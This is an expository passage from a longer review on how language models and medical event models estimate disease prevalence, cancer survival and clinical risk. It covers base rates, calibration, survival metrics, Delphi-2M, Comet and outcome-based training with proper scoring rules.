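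OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a proxy for it. Even a perfect copy of the data might not explain why the model associates a race with a disease, because counting words that occur together ignores what the sentences mean. A statement that tuberculosis is more common among Hispanic Americans and a passing mention of a Hispanic nurse near the word "tuberculosis" each add one to the count, though a model could learn far more from the statement. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that a model may connect race and disease through something else, such as poverty.

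Another likely cause of the exaggeration is how researchers collect the patient descriptions. When asked for one patient, an assistant tends to give its best example rather than a random draw. If it estimates that 60% of patients with a disease are women and always describes the most common kind of patient, 100 separate requests will produce 100 women. An estimate of 51% or 99% would give the same result, so researchers learn which sex the model rates as more common but not what percentage it estimates.

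Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show how strong this tendency is. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 separate requests. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 78% of its answers were 42. In the OLMo-2 family, the errors grew with every stage of post-training, though the base model was not accurate either.

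Describing the distribution in one reply worked far better. On the 70/30 task this is weak evidence, because the model only had to repeat numbers from the prompt. Jang and colleagues ran a more informative test with 100 opinion survey questions. When GPT-4o answered as 100 different invented people, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey. When it estimated the percentages directly, the figure fell to 22%. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that models can describe a distribution but struggle to sample from it, and that token probabilities were a poor guide to what they could describe.

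Instructing a model to follow real disease rates, as Xing and Gouliev did, therefore asks it to do something it does badly. Each request is separate, so the model cannot see which patients it has already invented and has to choose at random in the right proportions. Training can improve this. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had a small model answer the same prompt many times and gave each answer *x* the reward

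$$2\,\big(q(x)-\hat p(x)\big),$$

where q(x) is the share that the answer should have and p̂(x) is its share among the model's other answers. If a coin should land heads 60% of the time but 80% of the other answers are heads, "heads" earns −0.4 and "tails" earns 0.4. A reward for correct calls pushes the model to say heads every time, but this one pushes it back towards 60%. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%.

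A tendency to repeat the typical answer still does not explain why a model treats one kind of patient as typical. About 49% of Americans with high blood pressure are men, according to Krieger and colleagues, but 88% of the patients GPT-4 invented with the condition were men. If GPT-4 had always described the more common sex based on the true figure, it would have described women. Something else, perhaps the training text, must have skewed its output towards men.

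A better experiment would give the same model three tasks for each disease: invent one patient in each of many separate conversations, estimate the percentage of patients who belong to each group, and estimate the probability of the disease in cases that are identical except for race or gender. The most useful diseases would be those that text associates with one group and health statistics with another, such as tuberculosis. If the stated percentages matched the statistics but the invented patients all looked alike, the model would have learned the prevalence and still repeated a typical case. If the percentages were skewed in the same direction as the text, the text would be a more likely cause of the skew. To confirm this, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on text collections that differ only in how often they mention race or gender with each disease.

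### How a wrong base rate changes a diagnosis

The third task matters most to patients, because the meaning of a test result depends partly on the base rate, which is the frequency of a disease before any test. Suppose 500 men and 500 women see a doctor about breathlessness, and 100 of them have heart failure. If 50 of those 100 are women, the base rate is 10% for both sexes. If 90 are men, the same proportion as among GPT-4's invented patients, the base rate is 18% for men and 2% for women.

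Now suppose that a certain finding appears in 80% of people with heart failure and 10% of those without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heart failure given the finding is

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{finding})=\frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b+0.1\,(1-b)},$$

where *b* is the base rate. For a woman with the finding, the true probability is 0.08/0.17, or 47%. With the wrong base rate it is 0.016/0.114, or 14%. For a man, the wrong base rate raises the probability from 47% to 64%. If doctors ordered a heart scan whenever the probability exceeded 20%, they would scan the man but wrongly send the woman home. Stronger evidence would reduce the error without removing it. If the finding were 100 times as common in people with heart failure, the woman's probability would be 92% with the true base rate and 67% with the wrong one.

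A model that invents a skewed set of patients would not necessarily make this mistake. Krieger and colleagues tested diagnosis separately by changing only the gender in 50 real patients' notes and asking GPT-4o for ten possible diagnoses, 100 times for each version. The rank of the correct diagnosis changed significantly in 11 cases, falling lower on the list for women in eight and higher in three. The largest difference was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, which had an average position of 9.1 for women and 6.2 for men. But these aneurysms are much more common in men, so a good diagnostician would also consider them less likely in a woman with the same symptoms. This test can't be used to tell whether GPT-4o used the right base rate or an exaggerated one.

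Xing and Gouliev changed the patient's race in ten emergency cases and checked where each model ranked the experts' top three diagnoses. They found no significant differences for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3, although both had invented very unrepresentative patients. They could have missed small effects, since they collected only ten replies for each version of a case, but a model's invented patients appear to be a poor guide to how race affects its diagnoses.

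The invented patients can mislead people more directly. Some medical education platforms already use GPT-4 to write teaching cases, according to Krieger and colleagues. A student who studied 1,000 of GPT-4's heart failure cases would see only about 100 women, and might then apply the wrong base rate to real patients.

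## "How long do I have?": cancer survival estimates from a general language model

People with cancer often want to know how long they are likely to live. No text contains the answer for a patient who is still alive, so a language model can only have read how long other patients lived. Writing about cancer survival is more reliable than writing on most subjects, because cancer registries try to count every patient, not just the memorable ones, and researchers publish average survival for each type and stage.

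*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tests how well GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, estimates the survival of individual patients. The researchers gave the model a written description of each patient, without training it for the task, and compared its estimates with those of statistical models trained on the recorded survival of similar patients.

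### From a hospital record to a survival curve

The patients had lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer. Some of their records came from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, and the rest were private records from Providence, a network of 51 hospitals and over a thousand clinics in seven US states. For each test patient, a program turned the record into a short paragraph with details such as age, the stage of the cancer, where it had spread, its mutations and any earlier treatment. The model was asked for the probability that the patient would still be alive at each six-month point from now to ten years ahead. These 21 numbers form a survival curve, and the area under it gives an expected survival time.

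The main comparison was with random survival forests. Each forest had 1,000 decision trees. A tree sorts patients into groups that differ in how long they lived, using a series of questions such as whether the cancer is at stage 4. A new patient falls into one group in each tree, and the forest combines the survival of those groups. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues trained a separate forest for each cancer in each cohort on 80% of the patients and tested both methods on the other 20%.

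### When the date of death is unknown

Most studies of survival end while many patients are still alive, and some patients move away or stop attending. Researchers know only that these patients lived at least until their last contact, and they call such survival times censored. Leaving these patients out would make survival look too short, since the people who live longest are the most likely to be censored. Treating the last contact as a death would have the same effect.

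Zambrano Chaves and colleagues fill in the missing times from the survival of other patients. Suppose patients A, C and D died after 2, 4 and 6 years, and patient B was alive at the last contact, after 3 years. The two patients known to have lived past year 3 died after 4 and 6 years, so B gets their average, 5 years. The general formula for patient *i* among *n* patients is

$$n\,\hat\mu-(n-1)\,\hat\mu_{-i},$$

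where μ̂ is the average survival estimated from everyone, with an allowance for censoring, and μ̂<sub>−i</sub> is the same estimate without patient *i*. Here it gives 4 × 4.25 − 3 × 4, which is again 5. The average distance between a method's estimates and these times, real or filled in, is its censored mean absolute error. The filled-in time depends on when the hospital last saw the patient, but not on the patient's stage or treatment.

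The concordance index, or c-index, measures only the ranking. It is the share of usable pairs of patients in which the one who died first had the shorter estimate, with tied estimates counting as half. A pair is usable if we know who died first. A died before the other three, and C died before D, which makes four usable pairs. B could have died before or after C and D, so those two pairs don't count.

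| | A | B | C | D | Average error | c-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | died at 2 years | alive at 3 years (filled in as 5) | died at 4 years | died at 6 years | | |
| Individual estimates | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Four years for everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Every survival time doubled | 4 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 4.25 | 1.00 |

The first two sets of estimates have the same average error, although the second contains no information about who is at higher risk. The third has a perfect c-index but would badly mislead all four patients.

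### Close on survival time, weaker on risk

The table shows the errors for five of the ten groups of patients, along with how many had died and how long the hospitals had followed them on average.

| Cancer and cohort | Died | Average time on record | Error of GPT-5.6 Sol | Error of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 34.7% | 3.1 years | 5.52 years | 6.58 years |
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 51.2% | 2.5 years | 2.35 years | 2.16 years |
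| Lung, Providence | 62.2% | 3.0 years | 4.70 years | 4.32 years |
| Pancreatic, Providence | 73.9% | 2.1 years | 2.93 years | 2.77 years |
| Colorectal, Providence | 37.5% | 4.3 years | 7.71 years | 6.54 years |

For lung and pancreatic cancer, the language model's error was within 10% of the forest's. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, the language model's error was lower than the forest's, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. But both methods made large errors. In four of these groups, the average error was longer than the average time on record.

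The forest's c-index was higher than the language model's for every cancer in both cohorts. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, where the language model had the smaller error, its c-index was 0.75 and the forest's was 0.82, so the language model put 25% of usable pairs in the wrong order and the forest put 18%. For lung cancer, the language model scored 0.72 and the forest 0.76 in MSK-CHORD, and they scored 0.71 and 0.75 in Providence.

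The prostate result is weaker evidence for the language model than it appears. About 65% of those patients were alive at last contact, so most of the "true" survival times are filled in from cohort averages. Estimates near the average tend to score well against such times, and a method that correctly identifies a low-risk patient may not score any better for it. The forest also overestimated survival in this group throughout, while the language model underestimated it.

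For breast cancer in Providence, the paper's discussion reports a lower error for the language model than for the forest, but its results section implies that the forest did better. The discrepancy matters little because only 16.2% of those patients had died. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that the errors for this group are too compressed to take at face value.

### Why the two scores can disagree

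The study doesn't establish why the language model was closer to the forest on survival time than on ranking, so the explanation that follows is an interpretation.

Much of the error in predicting a survival time is due to chance, which no method can remove. Suppose every patient in a group has the same constant risk of dying, and half of them die within a year. The best single estimate is one year, and it will be wrong by one year on average. (With a constant risk, the average error of the median equals the median.) Suppose this group is mixed equally with another whose median is three years. A forecaster who knows which group each patient belongs to is wrong by an average of 2.0 years. A forecaster who can't tell the groups apart, and gives everyone the overall median of about 1.65 years, is wrong by an average of 2.18 years. That is only 9% worse, although the second forecaster cannot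 rank patients at all. Two methods with similar average errors can therefore differ greatly in how well they distinguish between patients.

GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates clearly reflected more than a single average survival time for each cancer. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues repeated the lung cancer test with only some of the details about each patient. In MSK-CHORD, a forest given only demographic details could barely rank patients (0.53) and had an error of 3.34 years, a full year more than the language model's error with all the details.

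Most of the language model's performance in that cohort came from the state of the disease, such as its stage and whether it had progressed. The c-index figures for lung cancer suggest where it fell behind:

| Details provided | GPT-5.6 Sol, MSK-CHORD | Forest, MSK-CHORD | GPT-5.6 Sol, Providence | Forest, Providence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the disease only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
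| All | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

In MSK-CHORD, the two methods scored equally well when given only the state of the disease. Adding the remaining details raised the forest's score by six points and the language model's by two. One possible explanation is that the language model had learned average survival by stage, which many texts report, but not how a patient's mix of mutations, laboratory results and sites of spread changes the risk within a stage, which few texts report. The forest could learn these effects from the deaths of thousands of patients. But in Providence, the other details helped the language model almost as much as the forest, so this can't be the whole explanation.

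The forest also had the advantage of learning from patients in the same hospitals as the test patients. It may have learned local record-keeping habits as well as facts about cancer. For example, if doctors order a test only when they are worried, a missing result suggests that they were not worried about that patient.

### Checking the whole curve

A survival curve can be wrong even if its expected survival time is about right. To check calibration, one can look at the survival probability each patient's predicted curve gives at the time of death. If the curves are right, a tenth of patients should die while their own curve is between 100% and 90%, another tenth between 90% and 80%, and so on down to zero. D-Calibration, the method Zambrano Chaves and colleagues used, tests whether the actual proportions differ from this pattern by more than chance would explain. A p-value below 0.05 counts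 as a failure.

The paper's text is inconsistent about the outcome. Its results section reports that the language model failed for every cancer in both cohorts, while its discussion describes the model as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence. The p-values in the supplement settle the matter:

| Cancer | GPT-5.6 Sol, MSK-CHORD | Forest, MSK-CHORD | GPT-5.6 Sol, Providence | Forest, Providence |
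|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | <0.001 | 0.33 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Breast | 0.01 | 0.13 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Colorectal | <0.001 | 0.27 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Pancreatic | <0.001 | 0.40 | <0.001 | 0.78 |
| Prostate | <0.001 | 0.08 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

The language model failed all ten tests, so the discussion is wrong. The forest passed all five in MSK-CHORD but only one in Providence.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of an error, and with enough patients even a small error will fail the test. This may partly explain why the forest passed in Providence only for pancreatic cancer, by far the smallest group there, with 708 test patients. Sample size doesn't explain the language model's failures in MSK-CHORD, where the forest passed on the same patients.

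The direction of the error matters more to patients. On average, the language model's curves stayed close to the observed ones for about the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence, then fell below them. One possible reason is that the statistics in its training text are old. A ten-year survival rate can only describe people who began treatment at least ten years earlier, often without newer drugs. The study's design added to the errors for long-lived patients. The prompt stopped at ten years, so the model's expected survival time could not exceed that, but some patients lived much longer.

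In other medical predictions, a language model can make the opposite error, ranking patients well but giving probabilities that are far too high. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, for the chance that each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain would die in hospital. It ranked them fairly well, scoring 0.874 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.913 for a model trained on outcomes. But it gave about 237 patients a probability of at least 50%, and only 83 of them died. Its average probability must therefore have been at least 27%, whereas the actual death rate was 20%. Adding a few example patients to the prompt, all of whom had died, raised the share of survivors given a probability of at least 50% from 44% to 62%.

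### Could the model have memorised the patients?

MSK-CHORD has been public since 2024, so its records may have been in GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. The Providence records were never public, and the researchers ran the test on a private service that does not use the data for training.

The lung cancer results give no sign that the language model had memorised patients from MSK-CHORD. Memorisation should have made it do better there, relative to the forest, than in Providence, but its error was 9% larger than the forest's in both cohorts and its c-index was 0.04 lower in both. Lung cancer is the only cancer for which the paper's text gives all the figures. The model had a clearly lower error than the forest only for prostate cancer, and that result does come from the public dataset. But memorised dates of death would also have improved its ranking of patients, which was much less accurate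 than the forest's.

Results from the private cohort can't show whether the language model worked out its estimates or recalled published averages for similar patients. This matters less to a patient, since a correct average is useful wherever it comes from. It would matter for a rare cancer with few published statistics, but the study included only common cancers.

### How doctors compare

Doctors also find survival hard to predict. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists in Sydney to estimate, for each of 102 new patients with incurable cancer, how long half of similar patients would live. Exactly half of the patients lived at least as long as estimated, so the estimates were well calibrated. But only 29% of the estimates were within a third of the patient's actual survival, and estimates were too long about as often as they were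 too short. The oncologists recorded no estimate for another 103 eligible patients, who may have been harder to judge.

Language models are therefore not alone in being right on average but imprecise for individuals. The oncologists were better calibrated than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison is loose, because the Sydney patients were all incurable and half died within a year. Doctors do worse with patients who are even closer to death. Stockler and colleagues cite a study of 468 hospice patients, who typically lived 24 days, in which 63% of the predictions were too optimistic.

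Doctors do not rank patients by expected survival especially well. Gensheimer, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Automated model versus treating physician for predicting survival time*, tested how well radiation oncologists could separate patients with metastatic cancer who would live for a year from those who would not. On a measure similar to the c-index, the doctors scored 0.72 and a model trained on 14,600 patients scored 0.77. These patients all had advanced disease, which makes them harder to tell apart, but the result still suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking, which Zambrano Chaves and colleagues call poor, is poor mainly by comparison with a specialised model.

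The few direct comparisons of doctors and language models are less informative than they look. *Human Versus Machine in Survival Prediction for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* (Sharma, Masarwa and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 patients with cancer pressing on the spinal cord by whether they lived for less than six months, six to twelve months, or longer. Oncologists predicted the right category for 47%. ChatGPT-4.5 was right for 36% when it relied on the medical literature and 53% when it calculated an established clinical score, and these differences could be due to chance. But 56 of the patients died within six months, so predicting this for everyone would have been more accurate than the oncologists or either ChatGPT method.

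A larger comparison, *From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models*, tested predictions of unplanned hospital visits within 30 days. From the same written descriptions of 404 cases, 35 doctors scored 0.65 for ranking the cases by risk and the best language models scored 0.74, while a model trained on medical records scored 0.79. The doctors could not examine or talk to the patients, which they would normally do.

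Doctors also misjudge the probability that a patient has a disease. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians on cases with reference answers from research. After a positive test for breast cancer, the true probability was 3% to 9%. The typical clinician answered 50%, and GPT-4 answered 8%. In another case, the question mentioned a urinary tract infection, but the patient only had harmless bacteria in the urine. The true probability of an infection after a positive test was at most 8%, while the typical clinician answered 80% and GPT-4 answered 90%. GPT-4 may have done better on the breast cancer case because misleading breast cancer tests are a standard teaching example. In the second case, it probably accepted the suggested diagnosis, as many of the clinicians did.

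### What a patient can take from an estimate

A model like GPT-5.6 Sol can give a rough idea of how long people with a similar cancer live, provided the patient supplies the relevant facts. In the lung cancer test, its ranking in MSK-CHORD was close to chance, at 0.52, when it had only demographic details. A patient who gives only their age and a diagnosis of lung cancer, without the stage or whether the disease has progressed, shouldn't expect the accuracy the study found.

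Asking the model again is not a good way to check its estimate, because it will probably give a similar answer. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues ran the MSK-CHORD test three times, each patient's estimate typically varied by only 0.23 years, far less than the average error. Their prompt also told the model that only accuracy mattered. A frightened patient is unlikely to phrase the question that way, and the study did not test how a chatbot would reply to one.

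A single number also leaves out what most patients need to know, which is how widely survival varies. Stockler and colleagues recommend turning the median into ranges. In their study, survival closely followed a curve on which the number of living patients halves over each period equal to the median, *m*. The share still alive after time *t* is then

$$S(t)=2^{-t/m}.$$

On this curve, 71% of patients are alive after half the median and 25% after twice the median, so about 46% die between those times. In the Sydney study, the actual figure was 61%. Roughly one patient in ten lives at least three to four times the median, and another one in ten dies within a sixth of it.

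If the median survival is 12 months, a doctor following this advice would explain that about half of similar patients live for between six months and two years, one in ten live for three to four years or more, and one in ten die within about two months. These multiples apply to advanced cancer, not to an early cancer that treatment may cure. A patient can ask a language model for the same kind of answer, but GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were too pessimistic about survival beyond the first few years.

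## Models trained on medical events and outcomes

In the cancer study, a statistical model trained on recorded deaths ranked patients by risk better than a general language model did. Developers can also use such records with the training methods behind language models. They can train a model on medical histories instead of prose, so that the next token it predicts is a diagnosis or a death. They can also reward an existing language model according to what later happened to each patient.

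### A life written in diagnoses

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, adapted the design of GPT-2 to predict disease. They replaced its word fragments with 1,258 tokens: 1,256 diagnoses, death, and "no event". A person's medical history becomes a short sequence, such as chickenpox at 4, asthma at 19 and high blood pressure at 52. The researchers inserted "no event" tokens at random, about once every five years, to break up long healthy stretches. Their model, Delphi-2M, also receives a person's sex, body mass index, and smoking and drinking habits, but does not predict them. It has only 2.2 million weights and was trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million British volunteers.

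A language model doesn't have to predict when the next word will come, but a forecast of illness is of little use without a date. Delphi-2M therefore has a second output, for the time to the next event. The two outputs together give each diagnosis *i* a rate λ<sub>i</sub>. If Λ is the sum of all the rates, then

$$P(\text{next event is }i)=\frac{\lambda_i}{\Lambda},\qquad \text{average wait}=\frac{1}{\Lambda}.$$

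Suppose diabetes has a 20% chance of being the next diagnosis for each of two people. The first gets a new diagnosis about once every ten years, so the rate for diabetes is 0.02 a year, and the chance of a diabetes diagnosis within a year is about 2%. The second gets a new diagnosis about once a year, so the rate is 0.2 and the chance is about 18%. An ordinary language model would give "diabetes" the same probability for both.

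With rates, it is easy to see what the training aims at. Suppose a group of similar people has *d* recorded cases of a disease over a total of *T* years of observation. The loss for a constant rate λ is then

$$\lambda T-d\ln\lambda ,$$

which is lowest at λ = *d*/*T*. Thirty cases in 10,000 years give a rate of 0.003 a year, which epidemiologists call the incidence of the disease. A model trained on prose would instead learn how often people write about it.

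### How well Delphi-2M predicts

Shmatko and colleagues measured ranking with the AUC, which is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a person who went on to get a disease than to a person who did not. They compared people of similar age and the same sex, so the AUC was not raised by the fact that older people are ill more often. For people outside the training data, the average AUC across diagnoses was about 0.76, and it was above 0.5 for 97% of diagnoses. Predicted rates also closely matched the observed numbers of cases within five-year age bands.

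Some of the short-term accuracy comes from illnesses that doctors are already investigating, since one diagnosis often follows another within weeks. When the researchers counted only diagnoses that came at least ten years after the prediction, the average fell to 0.70. They also tested the model, without retraining it, on the records of 1.93 million Danes, which lacked the lifestyle details. It scored 0.67, compared with 0.69 on later British records.

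Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors use. For diabetes, the model, which was given no blood test results, did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. Doctors also use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, which gives it an advantage few other tests would have. But the result shows that a long list of past diagnoses can predict a disease less accurately than one relevant measurement.

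The model can also simulate a life by repeatedly drawing an event and a waiting time from its predicted rates and adding them to the record. Shmatko and colleagues started such simulations from people's records at age 60. At ages 70 to 75, diseases were about as common in the simulations as in reality, but few simulated diagnoses matched the ones that person actually received. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% when the researchers used only age and sex. After 20 years, less than 14% of the simulated diagnoses were correct.

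Delphi-2M simulates health histories by drawing at random from the disease rates it predicts, so each disease appears about as often as it does in real histories. A version trained only on simulated histories still had an average AUC of 0.74 on real people. The patients that GPT-4 invented were far less representative, partly because an AI assistant tends to describe a typical case.

According to *TWICE* (2026), DT-Transformer adapts this design to the records of 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, and predicts 896 categories of disease.

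### Counting strokes in simulated futures

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) built a much larger model, Comet, which they describe in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. Most of them work at Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to hospitals, and others are at Microsoft and Yale. Their data cover 118 million patients, and they kept a tenth of these patients for testing. The tokens include diagnoses, laboratory results, drug orders, procedures, visits and intervals of time, such as "3-6 months". The largest version has 1 billion weights.

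Comet estimates a risk by simulating many continuations of a patient's record. If 12 of 60 simulated futures contain a stroke, the estimated risk of a stroke is 20%. Users can answer questions about any other event in the vocabulary from the same simulations, but the estimates are coarse for rare diseases. With 60 futures, the smallest estimate above zero is 1.7%. Even if Comet simulates events at the right rates, a patient with a true risk of 1% has a 55% chance of getting an estimate of zero, and a patient with a true risk of 3% has a 16% chance. Patients with different risks therefore often get the same estimate.

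Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks and compared it with models they had trained separately for each task. The table shows the number of tasks on individual disease risk on which the largest Comet had the higher AUC.

| Tasks | Number | Comet ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes: complications and later blood sugar | 14 | 10 |
| High blood pressure: complications | 10 | 4 |
| High cholesterol and other blood fats: complications | 8 | 0 |
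| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | 5 | 4 |
| First diagnosis of a disease | 6 | 1 |

Comet was ahead in 19 of these 43 tasks, but the result depends on the measure. Comet was ahead in all 11 tasks in the last two rows on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a model has few false alarms among the patients it ranks highest.

Epic, which now calls the model Curiosity, advertises that it beat the specialised models in a majority of the 78 tasks. Most of the other 35 tasks had easier comparisons. In 12 of them, Comet predicted what would happen during a visit and was compared with a list of events from the patient's past. In 18 more, it had to tell apart similar diseases of the liver and nearby organs or of the joints, while the researchers had trained the competing models on a much wider range of patients. Comet's win in predicting whether a patient would return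 to hospital within 30 days of discharge was more convincing. It scored 0.770, and the best specialised model scored 0.717.

Waxler and colleagues do not explain Comet's failure on the high cholesterol tasks, but their results suggest that the outcome being predicted matters more than the group of patients. All eight high cholesterol tasks concern the heart and blood vessels. On the eight such tasks for patients with diabetes or high blood pressure, Comet won only one and drew one. It did best on worsening kidney disease, where it won seven of eight tasks and drew the other.

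The kidney results may make Comet look better than it is, however. The strongest specialised models were usually decision trees that received a count of each token in the record, without the order. In Comet's data, a laboratory result is one token for the test followed by another for one of ten bands, from low to high. Every test uses the same ten band tokens, so the trees could tell that a patient had had a kidney test and that some result was high, but not whether the kidney result was high.

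Comet's tokens are themselves medical events, so a lower loss went with better predictions on nearly every medical task, unlike in the coin example, where a model with a lower loss gave a worse estimate of the truth. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that 20 organisations were validating Curiosity in August 2026. Epic plans to build Curiosity into its record software in March 2027.

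### What a record leaves out

Like web pages, diagnosis codes are written by people, who may have reasons other than the illness for recording them. A model trained on these codes still learns about the world indirectly, through what Hubinger and colleagues call a camera, although the codes are a better camera than web pages.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 2% chance of septicaemia, a severe infection of the blood, but researchers have hospital records for only 500 of them. Of those 500, 250 already have a hospital diagnosis, and 5 of these, or 2%, later have septicaemia on record. The other 750 people also have 5 recorded cases, or only 0.7%, because researchers lack hospital records for 500 of them. A model that fits the records perfectly will assign the first group three times the risk of the second, though the real risk is the same.

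For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M learned to predict rates ten times higher, on average, for people who already had some other hospital record. People who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, which explains part of the difference, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of it comes from how UK Biobank assembled its data.

Records also reflect doctors' suspicions. Comet gave many patients a risk of at least 10% for their eventual diagnosis weeks before they received it. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have picked up on the tests that doctors were already ordering. In that case, those doctors would learn little from the prediction. A patient in the records may also have done well only because of treatment, so Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the patterns in Delphi-2M as causal.

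Both projects also selected whom to include. UK Biobank recruited most participants when they were between 40 and 70, and people who had already died could not join, so the data understate early deaths and the diseases that cause them. Participants are also whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, and the data contain little about people over 80. Comet's data include only adults who had at least two visits within two years. In one test, Comet's probabilities for the number of visits in the coming year were, on average, within about 5 percentage points of the actual frequencies. But the test included only patients who had another visit after that year, so it excluded everyone who died during it.

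A realistic simulation can still have these problems. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that models that simulate patients convincingly also make it easier to produce futures that look plausible but are medically wrong.

### Scores that reward the true probability

Delphi-2M and Comet can make predictions only about the codes in their vocabularies. A language model can use a doctor's notes to answer a question written in ordinary words, such as whether the patient will need dialysis. To train it on outcomes, developers need a reward that is highest, on average, when the model outputs the true probability.

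Suppose the true chance is *q* and the model states *p*. Under the log score, it earns ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. This is the next-token loss with its sign reversed, so the average score is highest at *p* = *q*, just as the loss is lowest when a model matches the text distribution. That makes the log score a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and its average is

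$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Lower is better here, and the minimum is again at *p* = *q*. No forecaster can remove the remaining term, *q*(1 − *q*), because it is due to chance.

A reward for correct answers does not have this property. Suppose a program counts any probability above 50% as a "yes", any below as a "no", and pays one point for a correct call. For a patient with a 30% chance of needing dialysis, the average results are:

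| Stated probability | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Points for a correct call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.39 | 0.294 | 0.70 |
| 10% | −0.76 | 0.250 | 0.70 |
| 30% | −0.61 | 0.210 | 0.70 |
| 49% | −0.69 | 0.246 | 0.70 |

This reward gives the same points for every figure below 50%, so it doesn't train the model to distinguish a patient at 1% from one at 49%. Setting the reward equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome would not fix this, because it would push the model to an extreme, as rewarding correct calls of the coin did. The model would get the highest expected reward for this patient by stating zero.

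### Questions that later notes can answer

In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) used the log score to train a language model on MIMIC-III, a collection of records from intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training.

For each of 702 hospital stays, the researchers put the notes in order and cut them at a random point before discharge. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the notes from before the cut and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need a blood transfusion or die in hospital. In a separate step, it answered the questions using the notes from after the cut. This produced 6,900 questions, about a quarter of which had the answer "yes".

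The researchers trained a small set of extra weights for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model attempted each question four times, each time writing out its reasoning and giving a probability. The reward for each attempt was the log score of that probability, based on what had happened. The researchers kept 500 questions from other patients for the test.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
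|---|---|---|---|
| The same 24.8% for every question | 0.200 | | |
| gpt-oss-120b before this training | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b after this training | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.80 |

Before the training, gpt-oss-120b ranked the cases much better than chance, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that its Brier score was almost the same as that of a constant guess. Training improved both the calibration and the ranking.

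GPT-5 did almost as well without any training on these questions. Turtel and colleagues report that their model slightly outperformed it, but the Brier scores differed by only 0.0004. With about ten questions per stay, the 500 test questions cover only about 50 hospital stays, too few for such a small difference to be meaningful. The experiment shows that outcome training can greatly improve an open model, but not whether it would improve GPT-5.

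Even here, the target depends partly on what was written down. Gemini answered "yes" only if the later notes contained enough evidence, so it could treat a transfusion as not having happened because nobody mentioned it. Turtel and colleagues also point out that either model's original training data might have included MIMIC-III or work based on it.

### Death and sepsis

General language models look much weaker in a second study, *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which used records of vital signs and laboratory results taken at irregular times. The tasks included predicting death in hospital (the P12 dataset) and whether sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would begin within six hours (P19). The researchers compared GPT-5.1 with specialised models such as GRU-D, a neural network for measurements with gaps. They also trained their own language model, TRIAGE, which has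 only 4 billion weights.

| Model | AUPRC, death (P12) | AUPRC, sepsis (P19) |
|---|---|---|
| GRU-D | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.3 | 9.3 |
| TRIAGE | 59.0 | 53.8 |

GPT-5.1 scored 7 points lower than GRU-D at predicting death and 47 points lower at predicting sepsis. The sepsis gap was smaller when measured by AUC, which is less sensitive to false alarms. GPT-5.1 had an AUC of 0.72, and GRU-D had 0.90.

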